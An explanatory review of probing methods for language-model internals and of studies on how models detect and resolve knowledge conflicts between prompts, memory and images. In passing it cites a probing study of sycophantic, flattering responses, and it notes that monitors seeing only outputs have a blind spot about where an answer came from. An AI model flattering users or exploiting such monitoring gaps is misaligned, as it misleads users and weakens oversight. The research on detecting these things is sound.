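# What probes have revealed inside language models about knowledge conflicts, world states and theory of mind

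## How a probe reads a language model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, or of the situation the text describes, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Most of the computation in a language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, leaves no visible trace in the model's answer. Researchers use probes to find out whether they can learn something from that computation that the answer does not reveal.

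One language model repeats a false date from a document in its prompt, although it gives the right date when the document is absent. Another model, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, keeps producing legal moves, and probes can recover the position of the discs from its internal activity. A third model continues a story in which a character looks for her keys where she left them, unaware that someone has moved them. The output does not settle what happened inside the model in any of these cases. For example, the first model may have carried the right date through most of its computation and then dropped it, or it may never have retrieved it.

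### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers, several dozen in most current models. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. It repeats this process to produce its answer one token at a time.

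Nearly all present language models share an architecture, the transformer, in which two kinds of component do the updating. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector of a single token without access to any other. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the vector after layer ℓ is

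h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They usually attach probes to it because every layer reads from it and writes to it, but a probe can also take the output of a single attention head. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token. A 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 6,400 residual-stream activations, and a researcher has to choose which of them to probe.

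The choice of token affects what a probe measures. The state at a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so if a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, the text can influence the answer only through the tokens that follow. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) therefore distinguishes the text positions, the question positions and the last position. A probe on the final token of the text measures what the model has computed before it processes the question, while a probe on the final token of the prompt measures the state that produces the answer. The same property may be easy to read at one of these tokens and missing at the other.

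### The linear probe

The simplest probe takes an activation h, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squashes the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w form a vector of the same length as h, and w·h is the weighted sum. To train the probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, runs each through the model, and stores the activation at one layer and one token. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until p is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher tests the probe on held-out examples, then repeats the procedure at the next layer. For properties with more than two values, such as a square that may be empty, black or white, the probe has one set of weights per value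 and uses a softmax function instead of the sigmoid.

For example, a probe with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −1 can be applied to a two-entry activation h = (2, −1). The weighted sum is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, the score is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p = sigmoid(1.5), about 0.82, so the probe's prediction is that the property is probably present. Subtracting w from h gives (0.5, −1.5), whose weighted sum is 0. The score falls to −1 and p to about 0.27, so the prediction changes to probably absent. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and only the part of a movement that lies along w changes the score, so moving at right angles to it has no effect.

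This subtraction changed the probe's reading, as expected, because w defines the probe. Researchers who use a technique called steering make the same subtraction inside the model, run the remaining layers on the altered activation, and observe whether the model's output also changes.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) made the method common, although others had already trained similar classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers. They placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a deep image model, and found that the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. They explained that no layer can add information about the image that its input lacked, but later layers put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use, much as a photograph of a lion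 is more useful to a person than a printout of the same file's bytes.

### Accuracy, AUROC and macro-F1

Studies report probe performance in several ways, and the differences matter once someone compares a probe with the model's own answer.

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly, and it can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a probe that always outputs "true" has an accuracy of 0.90 even though it ignores the model's internal state. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by averaging the F1 values of all labels with equal weight. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A label's precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and its recall is the share of examples with that label that the probe identifies. In this example, F1 is about 0.95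 for "true" and 0 for "false", so macro-F1 is about 0.47.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) measures how well scores rank examples, regardless of the labels a classifier assigns. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect order, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the order is reversed. When Laubrock asked GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, its confidence ratings tended to rank them in reverse, with an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt.

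AUROC does not depend on where the cut-off lies, whereas accuracy can be low either because a model ranks statements poorly or because its cut-off is badly placed. A model may rank statements well and still answer "true" to nearly all of them. Comparing a probe's AUROC with the accuracy of the model's answers would then exaggerate the gap between internals and output, since part of that gap comes from the cut-off. Laubrock avoids this problem by scoring both on the same scale, using the difference in log probability between the two possible answer words as the model's graded judgement. The probe also has an advantage that is harder to remove, because it has been trained on labelled examples of exactly this task and, in most studies, the model has not.

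### What a high score can hide

A good score on held-out data shows that the property is decodable, but not why. Many of the possible reasons are less interesting, and each of the usual controls addresses one of them.

A probe's high accuracy may come from the probe learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Had the tags been redrawn for each occurrence, the probe could have learned nothing that applied to held-out sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP probe, which inserts a non-linear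 layer between activation and output, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP, although their accuracy on the real tags was almost the same.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer probably makes each word's identity easier to extract, which helps a probe that memorises.

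The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which suggested that the probe was unselective, but other tests indicated that it was not. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that the random-label test suits properties of single words and transfers less obviously to whole sentences. Later studies have had to adapt the test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states taken from a model's written reasoning, where the obvious shortcut for a probe is to use a state's position in the chain. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average AUROC margin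 of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, because random layers still transform the input and some of these transformations happen to help a linear classifier. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, the probes' test error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. Running the same probe on a randomised copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from architecture and chance. If the probe does clearly better on the trained model, training contributed to the score, but perhaps only by making it easier to identify which words occurred.

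This last possibility calls for a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the input text and no activations. A common version is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight for words that appear in many texts. The gap between probe and baseline varies widely across studies. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which probes for flattering or over-agreeable responses, the word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe for Gemma-3-12B-IT and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The wording alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the Gemma probe's performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports about 90% for its probes of how demanding a question is and substantially less for shallow text classifiers. In *Before the Choice*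 (2026), which looks for traces of possible continuations before a model picks one, a baseline using seven text features and the model's observed choice outperformed the probe, with a paired accuracy of 0.195 against 0.020.

A probe's advantage over a text-only baseline is hard to interpret, because an activation depends on both the text and the model's weights. If the text alone determines the property, as a list of moves determines a board position, a strong enough text classifier must eventually match the probe. The margin then measures how much work the model has already done, not the presence of information from outside the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares its probes with two representations from a modern text-embedding model with 3,072 dimensions, a much stronger baseline than word counts, and still claims only an advantage over those particular predictors. Facts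 are different because the wording of a sentence about an unfamiliar city doesn't show whether it is true, so a probe that generalises to new cities must draw on information in the weights.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes for a model's decision to intervene with a classifier given only the prompt. The probes do only modestly better before the model writes out its reasoning, but substantially better afterwards. *Why2Speak* infers that the decision takes shape during the reasoning. That is plausible, though comparing the later probes with a classifier that also received the written reasoning would be a stricter test.

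The remaining control is to make the probe smaller. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their MLP from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real task barely fell (to 97.2%), while accuracy on random labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. A linear probe is simpler still, and one reason to prefer it is that transformer components also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so later layers could read any property that a linear probe can. Not everyone prefers simple probes. Belinkov describes one school that holds that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, and another that measures accuracy and complexity together. The two sides seem to be answering different questions, since a powerful probe bounds what anyone could compute from an activation, while a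 weak one indicates what the model has already made explicit. A linear probe misses properties that are encoded non-linearly, so its failure does not show that a property is absent. *Before the Choice* shows the risk of relying on a negative result, since a follow-up check found its original probe insensitive to the identities of the labels it was supposed to distinguish.

The baselines used to judge probes have changed since Hewitt and Liang's paper. Belinkov's review lists the most frequent label, static word vectors and randomised models as typical comparisons, while several of the 2026 studies instead report how much better the probe does than a text classifier. Researchers have also become more careful about their own analysis choices. A study that tries every layer and reports the best one on the test set will overstate decodability, so *Why2Speak* selects layers using only the training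 data. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report control tasks, use the least expressive probe that works, show the trend over all layers instead of the peak, and repeat the result with other seeds and data splits. They also recommend separating claims about encoding from causal claims, and testing the causal claims by intervention.

### Decodable is not the same as causally used

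The controls described so far do not examine the model's behaviour, so they cannot show whether later layers use the property. Any process that depends on an input carries traces of it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with a pond. If someone throws block letters into it, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

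Belinkov's review describes direct evidence that probes can decode properties a language model does not use. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes still learned to predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss of performance. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, which improved its performance on examples designed to test agreement. Models therefore use some decodable properties and not others, and a probe's score is not enough to tell which.

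Laubrock's study includes 748 matched pairs of negated statements about the location of cities, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in all six model families. Yet several base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, answered poorly when the prompt asked whether a statement was true. This is among the clearest examples in the literature of a model's internal state carrying information that is missing from its output. It would still be hasty to say that these base models "know" which statements are true, because the truth value that probes could decode did not guide their answers as knowledge normally would.

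### Changing the activation

To find out whether a model uses a signal to produce its output, researchers change the signal and observe the output. The two-dimensional example shows how the main interventions differ. In the last row, the source is a second input whose activation is (−1, 1).

| Change to h = (2, −1) | New activation | w·h | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
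| Steering by −w | (0.5, −1.5) | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Steering by −2w | (−1, −2) | −2.5 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Ablation of w | (0.5, −1.5) | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Interchange along w | (−0.1, −1.7) | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to an activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv. The direction may be a probe's weight vector or the difference between the average activations of two classes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Anthropic's researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider such a causal role part of what makes an internal signal a representation. But ten times the maximum is far outside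 the range of ordinary use, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change something. Laubrock's steering tests therefore use steps of two standard deviations and compare the effect with that of 100 control directions. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution, a push may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Ablation removes a direction from the activation instead of pushing along it. The formula is h − (w·h / |w|²) w, where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. In the table, ablation gives the same result as steering by −w only because w·h and |w|² both happen to equal 2.5. For h = (4, 0), steering by −w leaves a score of 2.5, while ablation brings the score to −1, the value of b. Ablation gives every activation this same score, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. If the model's performance drops, the direction mattered, but unchanged performance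 is weaker evidence that it didn't, since the model may carry a second copy of the information elsewhere.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, copies all or part of an activation from one run into another. Suppose two stories differ only in whether the keys are in the drawer or the box. The researcher runs the model on the drawer story (the source), stores an activation, and inserts it at the corresponding place in a run on the box story (the base). If that activation carries the location and later layers use it, the model should now answer "drawer". An advantage over steering is that the inserted values come from a real input. However, swapping the full activation moves everything it contains, so something other than the location may have changed the answer. The last row of the table shows a narrower version, which replaces only the base activation's component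 along w.

That raises the problem of which component to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a toy network that computes "p and q". The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the base input p = 0, q = 1, the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. For the source input p = 1, q = 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first hidden number alone stood for p, copying 0.60 into the base run would make the output true. But the output stays false, since 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, because the network spreads p over both numbers. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating forward again makes the output true, as predicted.

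Nobody knows the rotation for a real model in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, with variables such as "where the keys are", and uses it to compute what the output should be after each swap. An optimiser then searches for the rotation under which swapping a few coordinates produces those outputs, while the language model stays frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, with another subspace set aside for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Researchers measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. On a task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached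 100%, while the best brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%.

Since DAS learns from data, it raises the same concern as a large probe. Geiger and colleagues tested it on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a space that large contains some random structure to exploit. They also applied DAS to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found what appeared to be a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping its value changed the output exactly as predicted. But a second search within that subspace split it almost completely into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the label "entailment" was wrong despite the successful swaps.

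## Detecting knowledge conflicts in a model's activations

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement about a fact between two sources of information available to a language model. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it using F(i), the set of simple factual statements that source i supports. Sources i and j conflict when a statement in F(i) and a statement in F(j) cannot both be true.

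Most research concerns conflicts between the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge, often called its memory, which is what the model can state from its weights alone. For example, a model may answer from memory that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, while a document in the prompt gives 1899. Memory can also conflict with itself, because training data contain contradictory claims. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studies this kind, which it calls intra-memory conflict. In models that accept images, a picture can contradict the text of the prompt, or it can contradict memory, as a picture of a boat sailing across desert sand does. Two parts of a prompt can also conflict while both agree with memory. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vegan cooking instructions alongside a classic tiramisu recipe,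 which is accurate but breaks the instructions because it contains eggs and mascarpone.

Whether a prompt conflicts with memory depends on the model as well as the text. If a document gives the wrong opening year, there is no conflict for a model that never learned the right one. A model that did learn it may still copy the year from the document without retrieving its own. Tang and colleagues distinguish an objective conflict, a contradiction that exists given the input and the model's stored knowledge, from an effective conflict, in which the model relies on incompatible facts at some step of its reasoning. In their experiments, 78% to 90% of the inputs with an objective conflict led to an effective one, depending on the model. Researchers can create objective conflicts by editing a prompt, but they need other evidence to show that the model registers them.

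### Prompts that agree or disagree with memory

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for that evidence with linear probes. They first asked the model each question without any document (a closed-book test) to establish what it remembered. They then paired the question with a passage that supported either the remembered answer or a different one. For the Eiffel Tower, one passage would contain the year 1889 and the other 1899. All prompts included the same three worked examples to show the model the answer format.

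Next, they ran the model on both versions and stored its activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they trained separate logistic regressions on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output to distinguish conflicting prompts from agreeing ones. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and no question appeared in both the training and the test data.

The questions came from three datasets. The main one, NQ-Swap, takes passages that answer a question and replaces the answer with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. According to *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026), it contains 4,746 pairs of agreeing and conflicting passages. The other two were Macnoise, from research on counterfactual passages in retrieved documents,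 and ConflictQA, from research on how models behave when evidence contradicts their memory.

In Llama3-8B, a 32-layer model, the probes performed at chance in the early layers. Performance rose from about layer 8, peaked at layer 14 with about 90% accuracy, and then declined slightly until the last layer. After layer 14, probes on the attention and MLP outputs did much worse than probes on the residual stream, which suggests that later components add little information about the conflict. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on all three datasets, with a peak around layers 13 and 14.

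Other studies show that the label can be decoded in several model families, although the accuracy and the best layer vary. A companion paper by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, reports the same rise towards the middle layers in Gemma2-9B. Laraspata and colleagues repeated the Llama3-8B experiment and reached about 80% at layer 13. Yen's *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports 88% at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

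Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models have internal mechanisms for identifying knowledge conflicts. They also trained probes to predict which source the model would follow, and the accuracy of these probes peaked in slightly later layers.

### What else the probe could detect

The experiment does not establish the conclusion about internal mechanisms, because the labels describe the prompts and not the model. Agreeing and conflicting prompts contain different passages, so the probe may have learned to detect edited text rather than a conflict with the model's memory. For example, if someone replaces "Paris" with "Lisbon" in a passage about the Eiffel Tower, the rest of the passage may still mention the Seine, and a reader who had never heard of the tower could suspect a mistake.

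Keeping questions separate between training and test data does not solve this problem, since alterations in new passages may have the same recognisable features. Chance-level accuracy in the early layers does not rule out superficial cues either. Early layers contain plenty of information about wording, but the probe reads only the last token, which in the companion paper's prompts is always a colon. The colon's activation starts out the same in every prompt and can differ only once attention heads have moved information from the passage to it. A probe for any property of the passage, including its wording, would therefore begin at chance.

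Zhao and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline, which would be a useful control. A classifier based on word counts would probably do badly on NQ-Swap, because the replacement answers are of the same type as the originals, so a fair test would need a stronger text classifier. However, a strong enough classifier might itself have learned when the Eiffel Tower opened, and then its success would not show whether the probe detects a knowledge conflict or only surface features of the text.

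A better control would vary what the model remembers independently of whether the passage has been altered. The two explanations then make different predictions:

| Passage | Closed-book answer | Prediction if the probe detects conflict | Prediction if it detects alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | No | No |
| Altered | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Altered | None | No | Yes |
| Original | Wrong | Yes | No |

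The published experiments compare the first two rows, where the predictions are identical. None of the NQ-Swap studies discussed here reports separate results for the last two rows. Laraspata and colleagues, for example, count all 4,746 altered passages as conflicts, with no separate category for questions the model could not answer.

Yen ran the most thorough controls so far, although they address a slightly different question. Yen changed one year in each of a set of biographies of well-known people, then asked Qwen2.5-7B to split each biography into separate claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Both groups came from altered biographies and the same instruction, so a probe that only detects altered passages should not be able to tell them apart. Yen then applied the NQ-Swap probes without retraining them, and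 the last-layer probe separated the groups with an AUC of 0.98.

That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because 95% of randomly chosen directions at the same layer had an AUC between 0.09 and 0.91. An arbitrary direction often separates such a small set of similar claims quite well. After Yen corrected for having tested 21 layers, only the last layer still beat the random directions, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. At layer 20, where the probe was most accurate on NQ-Swap itself, its AUC on the biographies was just 0.63. Probes trained directly on the claims reached 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the direction learned from NQ-Swap mostly failed to capture it. The comparison also couldn't test whether the probe detects a conflict, because the text contradicted the model's memory in both groups. The groups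 differed in whether the model answered from memory or copied the text.

Yen also found that splitting NQ-Swap at random into training and test data can lower a probe's accuracy. One version of a question can end up in the training data and its near-copy, which has the opposite label, in the test data. The probe then tends to give the test prompt the training prompt's label. At layer 8, accuracy was 24% with a random split and 56% when both versions were kept on the same side of the split. The split used by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem.

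A second transfer test used false answers instead of altered passages. Laraspata and colleagues gave Llama3-8B questions along with other models' answers, many of which were false. They reasoned that a false answer contradicts the model's memory if the model has learned the right one, so a conflict probe should respond to it. But AUROC stayed close to 0.5, and accuracy fell in layers 15 to 25, where the same probes had detected conflicts well. In the reverse test, probes trained to detect hallucinations in Falcon-7B also stayed near chance on NQ-Swap.

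The conflict probe is therefore not a general detector of falsehoods. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that the probe responds to any contradiction between prompt and memory, because it should then have flagged at least the false answers about facts the model had learned. The evidence is weak because the prompts had a different format from those used in training, and nobody checked how many of the facts Llama3-8B had learned.

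### Using a conflict probe to improve answers

Conflict detection is useful in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy in this setting fell from 71% to 59% when irrelevant passages were added, and to 56% when the documents contradicted the model's memory. The paper's system, ProbeRAG, uses a probe to find the contradictions and then directs the model's attention to them.

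Gao and colleagues first collected statements that agreed with a model's memory and created a contradictory version of each. They plotted the resulting hidden states with t-SNE, which compresses long vectors into a two-dimensional picture. The agreeing and conflicting statements formed two clusters, which blurred when the researchers added irrelevant text. Gao and colleagues describe the two classes as linearly separable, but separate clusters in a t-SNE plot do not establish this, because t-SNE is non-linear. ProbeRAG's probe, a three-layer MLP, is also non-linear.

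Because irrelevant text blurs the signal, ProbeRAG first uses GPT-4o to break the retrieved documents into single statements and keeps the ten most similar to the question. It passes each statement through the unmodified model, and the probe classifies the resulting hidden state. The system then places markers around the conflicting statements. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model with the loss

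L = (1 − λ) × L(answer) + λ × L(attention),

where L(answer) is the usual loss for predicting text and L(attention) is the average of 1 − α. Here α is the attention weight that a later token gives to a token inside the markers, so the second term penalises the model for ignoring marked statements. A larger λ kept increasing attention to them, but accuracy peaked when λ was between 0.1 and 0.3 and then declined.

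Gao and colleagues trained the probe on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts before and after a fictitious edit. The probes for three models were 97% to 98% accurate on new MQuAKE examples and 80% to 89% on three other benchmarks. Because the examples are single statements, no surrounding passage can reveal the alteration, as it can in NQ-Swap. But the original facts are generally true and the edited ones false, so the probe may have learned to recognise false or implausible statements rather than statements that contradict the model's memory. These differ only where the model's memory is wrong, so testing the probe on facts that the model remembers incorrectly would show which kind it detects.

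Whatever the probe detects, its output improves the system's answers. On the FaithEval benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the reference answers, was 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, and 74.4 with the standard probe. The improvement therefore depended on marking the right statements. ProbeRAG reads the conflict signal from outside the model and writes the result back into the prompt, so the improvement does not show that the original model used the signal. The higher score also reflects following the documents more closely, even where they contradict established facts, which is desirable only when the documents are more reliable than the model's memory.

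### Conflicts that involve images

The studies described so far take one activation per prompt or statement. A model that reasons at length before answering may encounter a conflict at any point, so Tang and colleagues probed every token it wrote. They collected more than 7,500 reasoning texts from three models that accept images, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 11 billion. They paired about 1,000 photographs with misleading descriptions to create conflicts between image and text. They used AI-generated pictures of scenes that violate common sense to create conflicts between image and memory. For conflicts between text and memory, they took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, and listed wrong answers in the prompt. A language model then marked the passages in which a conflict was active, and they trained the probe to classify each token as one of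 the three types of conflict or as "no conflict".

Linear probes reached AUCs between 93.2% and 98.8% when the researchers took the highest score within each marked passage. Detecting single tokens was much harder. The probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Conflicts between image and memory were the hardest to find, with 67.1% of their tokens missed. When the probe did flag a conflict token, it identified the type correctly in 99.4% of cases for text against memory, 94.8% for image against text and 80.7% for image against memory.

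The high accuracy on types probably exaggerates what the probe has learned about conflicts. Each type came from a different source and had its own prompt format. For instance, all the TruthfulQA prompts list several reasons and ask whether they are correct, while the prompts with impossible scenes require a fixed four-step analysis. A probe could tell the types apart by recognising these formats. The contrast between conflict and no conflict is less vulnerable to this problem because both kinds of token occur within the same reasoning text. But its labels come from the words the model wrote, so a text-only baseline might also do well. Tang and colleagues compare linear probes with MLP probes, which does not test this possibility.

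### When memory conflicts with itself

An intra-memory conflict requires both versions of a fact to be in the model's weights, so researchers cannot create one by editing the prompt. Pham and colleagues therefore further trained four small models (GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B) on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as where they studied. They trained a second copy of each model on the same data without the contradictory versions. Both copies then received the same prompt, for example "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and differed only in what they had learned, a kind of control that the experiments on altered passages lack.

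Pham and colleagues used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, showing which next token the model would predict at that point. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the uncertainty of this prediction fell equally in both copies through the middle layers. From layer 40, it kept falling in the copy with consistent memories but rose in the copy with contradictory ones. The other three models showed the same pattern near their last layers.

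To test whether these late layers influence the answer, the researchers copied attention outputs from the consistent model into the contradictory one and counted how often the answer switched to the other university or employer. In every model, the most effective layer was among the last few. Copying that layer's output changed 21% to 67% of answers about fictional people, depending on the model. The rate was lower in all four models on DynamicQA, a dataset of real-world facts, ranging from 14% to 43%. This may be partly because real facts appear in the original training data in ways nobody controlled. On DynamicQA, fewer attention heads supported just one of the two competing answers, an average of about 5 to 11 per example compared with 7 to 14 for the fictional people.

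Pham and colleagues also looked for a universal circuit, a fixed group of attention heads that handles conflicts on any subject. They selected the heads that contributed strongly to one of the competing answers in at least half of the examples. Intervening on these heads changed no more than 29% of the answers about real-world facts in any model, and only 3% in GPT2-XL. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. They add that a better search might still find shared components, and their interventions did not cover the MLPs. If they are right, a probe could detect a conflict even in a model with no component that detects conflicts, because the probe itself could pick up the two competing signals.

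### Why the layers differ

The studies locate conflicts at quite different depths:

| Conflict | Model | Method | Strongest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and memory | Llama3-8B | Linear probe, last prompt token | Layer 14 of 32 |
| Prompt and memory | Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe, last prompt token | Layer 20 of 28 |
| Image, text and memory | Two 7B models | Linear probe, generated tokens | Layers 15–22 |
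| Image, text and memory | Llama-3.2V-11B | Linear probe, generated tokens | Layer 39 |
| Memory and memory | GPT2-XL | Logit lens, last prompt token | Layers 40–47 of 48 |

The kind of conflict could plausibly explain this, but the evidence cannot confirm it because the methods also differ. A contradictory passage is available from the first layer, so the model can compare it with memory as soon as it has retrieved the relevant fact. In an intra-memory conflict, the model must retrieve two facts before they can conflict, which may take longer. But the logit lens shows a conflict only once it affects the next-token prediction, whereas a linear probe can pick up information that the model has not yet turned into a prediction. The lens is also less reliable in early layers, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge. Models differ even when the method and kind of conflict are the same, as both pairs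 of rows for linear probes show. A fair comparison would train the same probe on both kinds of conflict in one model.

The choice of token to probe also matters. Jiang and colleagues built 1,271 sets of prompts in which the task and instructions stay the same while the retrieved text either supports or partly violates the instructions. Across nine models, the share of valid answers averaged 26% with conflicting text and 73% to 78% with supportive text. In four of the models, they also tracked how likely a valid answer was relative to an invalid one. The gap between the supportive and conflicting runs was widest after three to four generated tokens on average, and it peaked during prompt processing in fewer than 6% of cases. In Gemma-3-12B, replacing the residual stream near that point with its counterpart from the supportive run raised the log probability of valid answers relative to invalid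 ones by 4.96, compared with only 0.47 when the replacement covered the whole retrieved passage. A probe on the last prompt token would therefore usually read the activations before this kind of conflict has its full effect on the answer.

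## Telling whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory

A probe that detects a conflict between a document and a model's memory does not show which of the two the model will follow, or whether its answer will be true. Suppose a model wrongly remembers Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a document in its prompt correctly names Canberra. The conflict exists whether the model gives the true answer from the prompt or the false one from memory. If the document also named Sydney, there would be no conflict, but the answer "Sydney" would still be false. Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it came from the prompt or from memory.

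Internal evidence would be most useful in this last case. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a blind spot of any monitor that sees only outputs. This case is probably common in systems that retrieve documents, because many of those documents also appear in the training data.

### Predicting which source wins a conflict

Conflicts are the easiest cases to label, because the answer shows which source the model used. Zhao and colleagues took the conflicting prompts from their detection experiment and sorted them by whether the model gave the passage's answer or the remembered one. They then trained probes on the last prompt token to predict which answer the model would give before it wrote anything. In Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap, performance rose until layer 16, two layers after the probe for detecting conflicts peaked. On Macnoise and in Llama2-7B, performance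 peaked around layer 17.

Every prompt in this experiment contains conflicting evidence, so this probe cannot succeed just by detecting an altered passage. That possibility was the main doubt about the conflict probe. This probe could still use the topic of the question, for instance if the model resists false claims about famous people more often than false claims about obscure ones.

Zhao and colleagues infer that the model chooses a source after it has detected the conflict. The order of the peaks fits this, but a peak only marks the layer where a linear probe reads a property most easily. Both signals build up gradually over many of the same layers, so a gap of two or three layers between separately trained probes is weak evidence for two successive steps.

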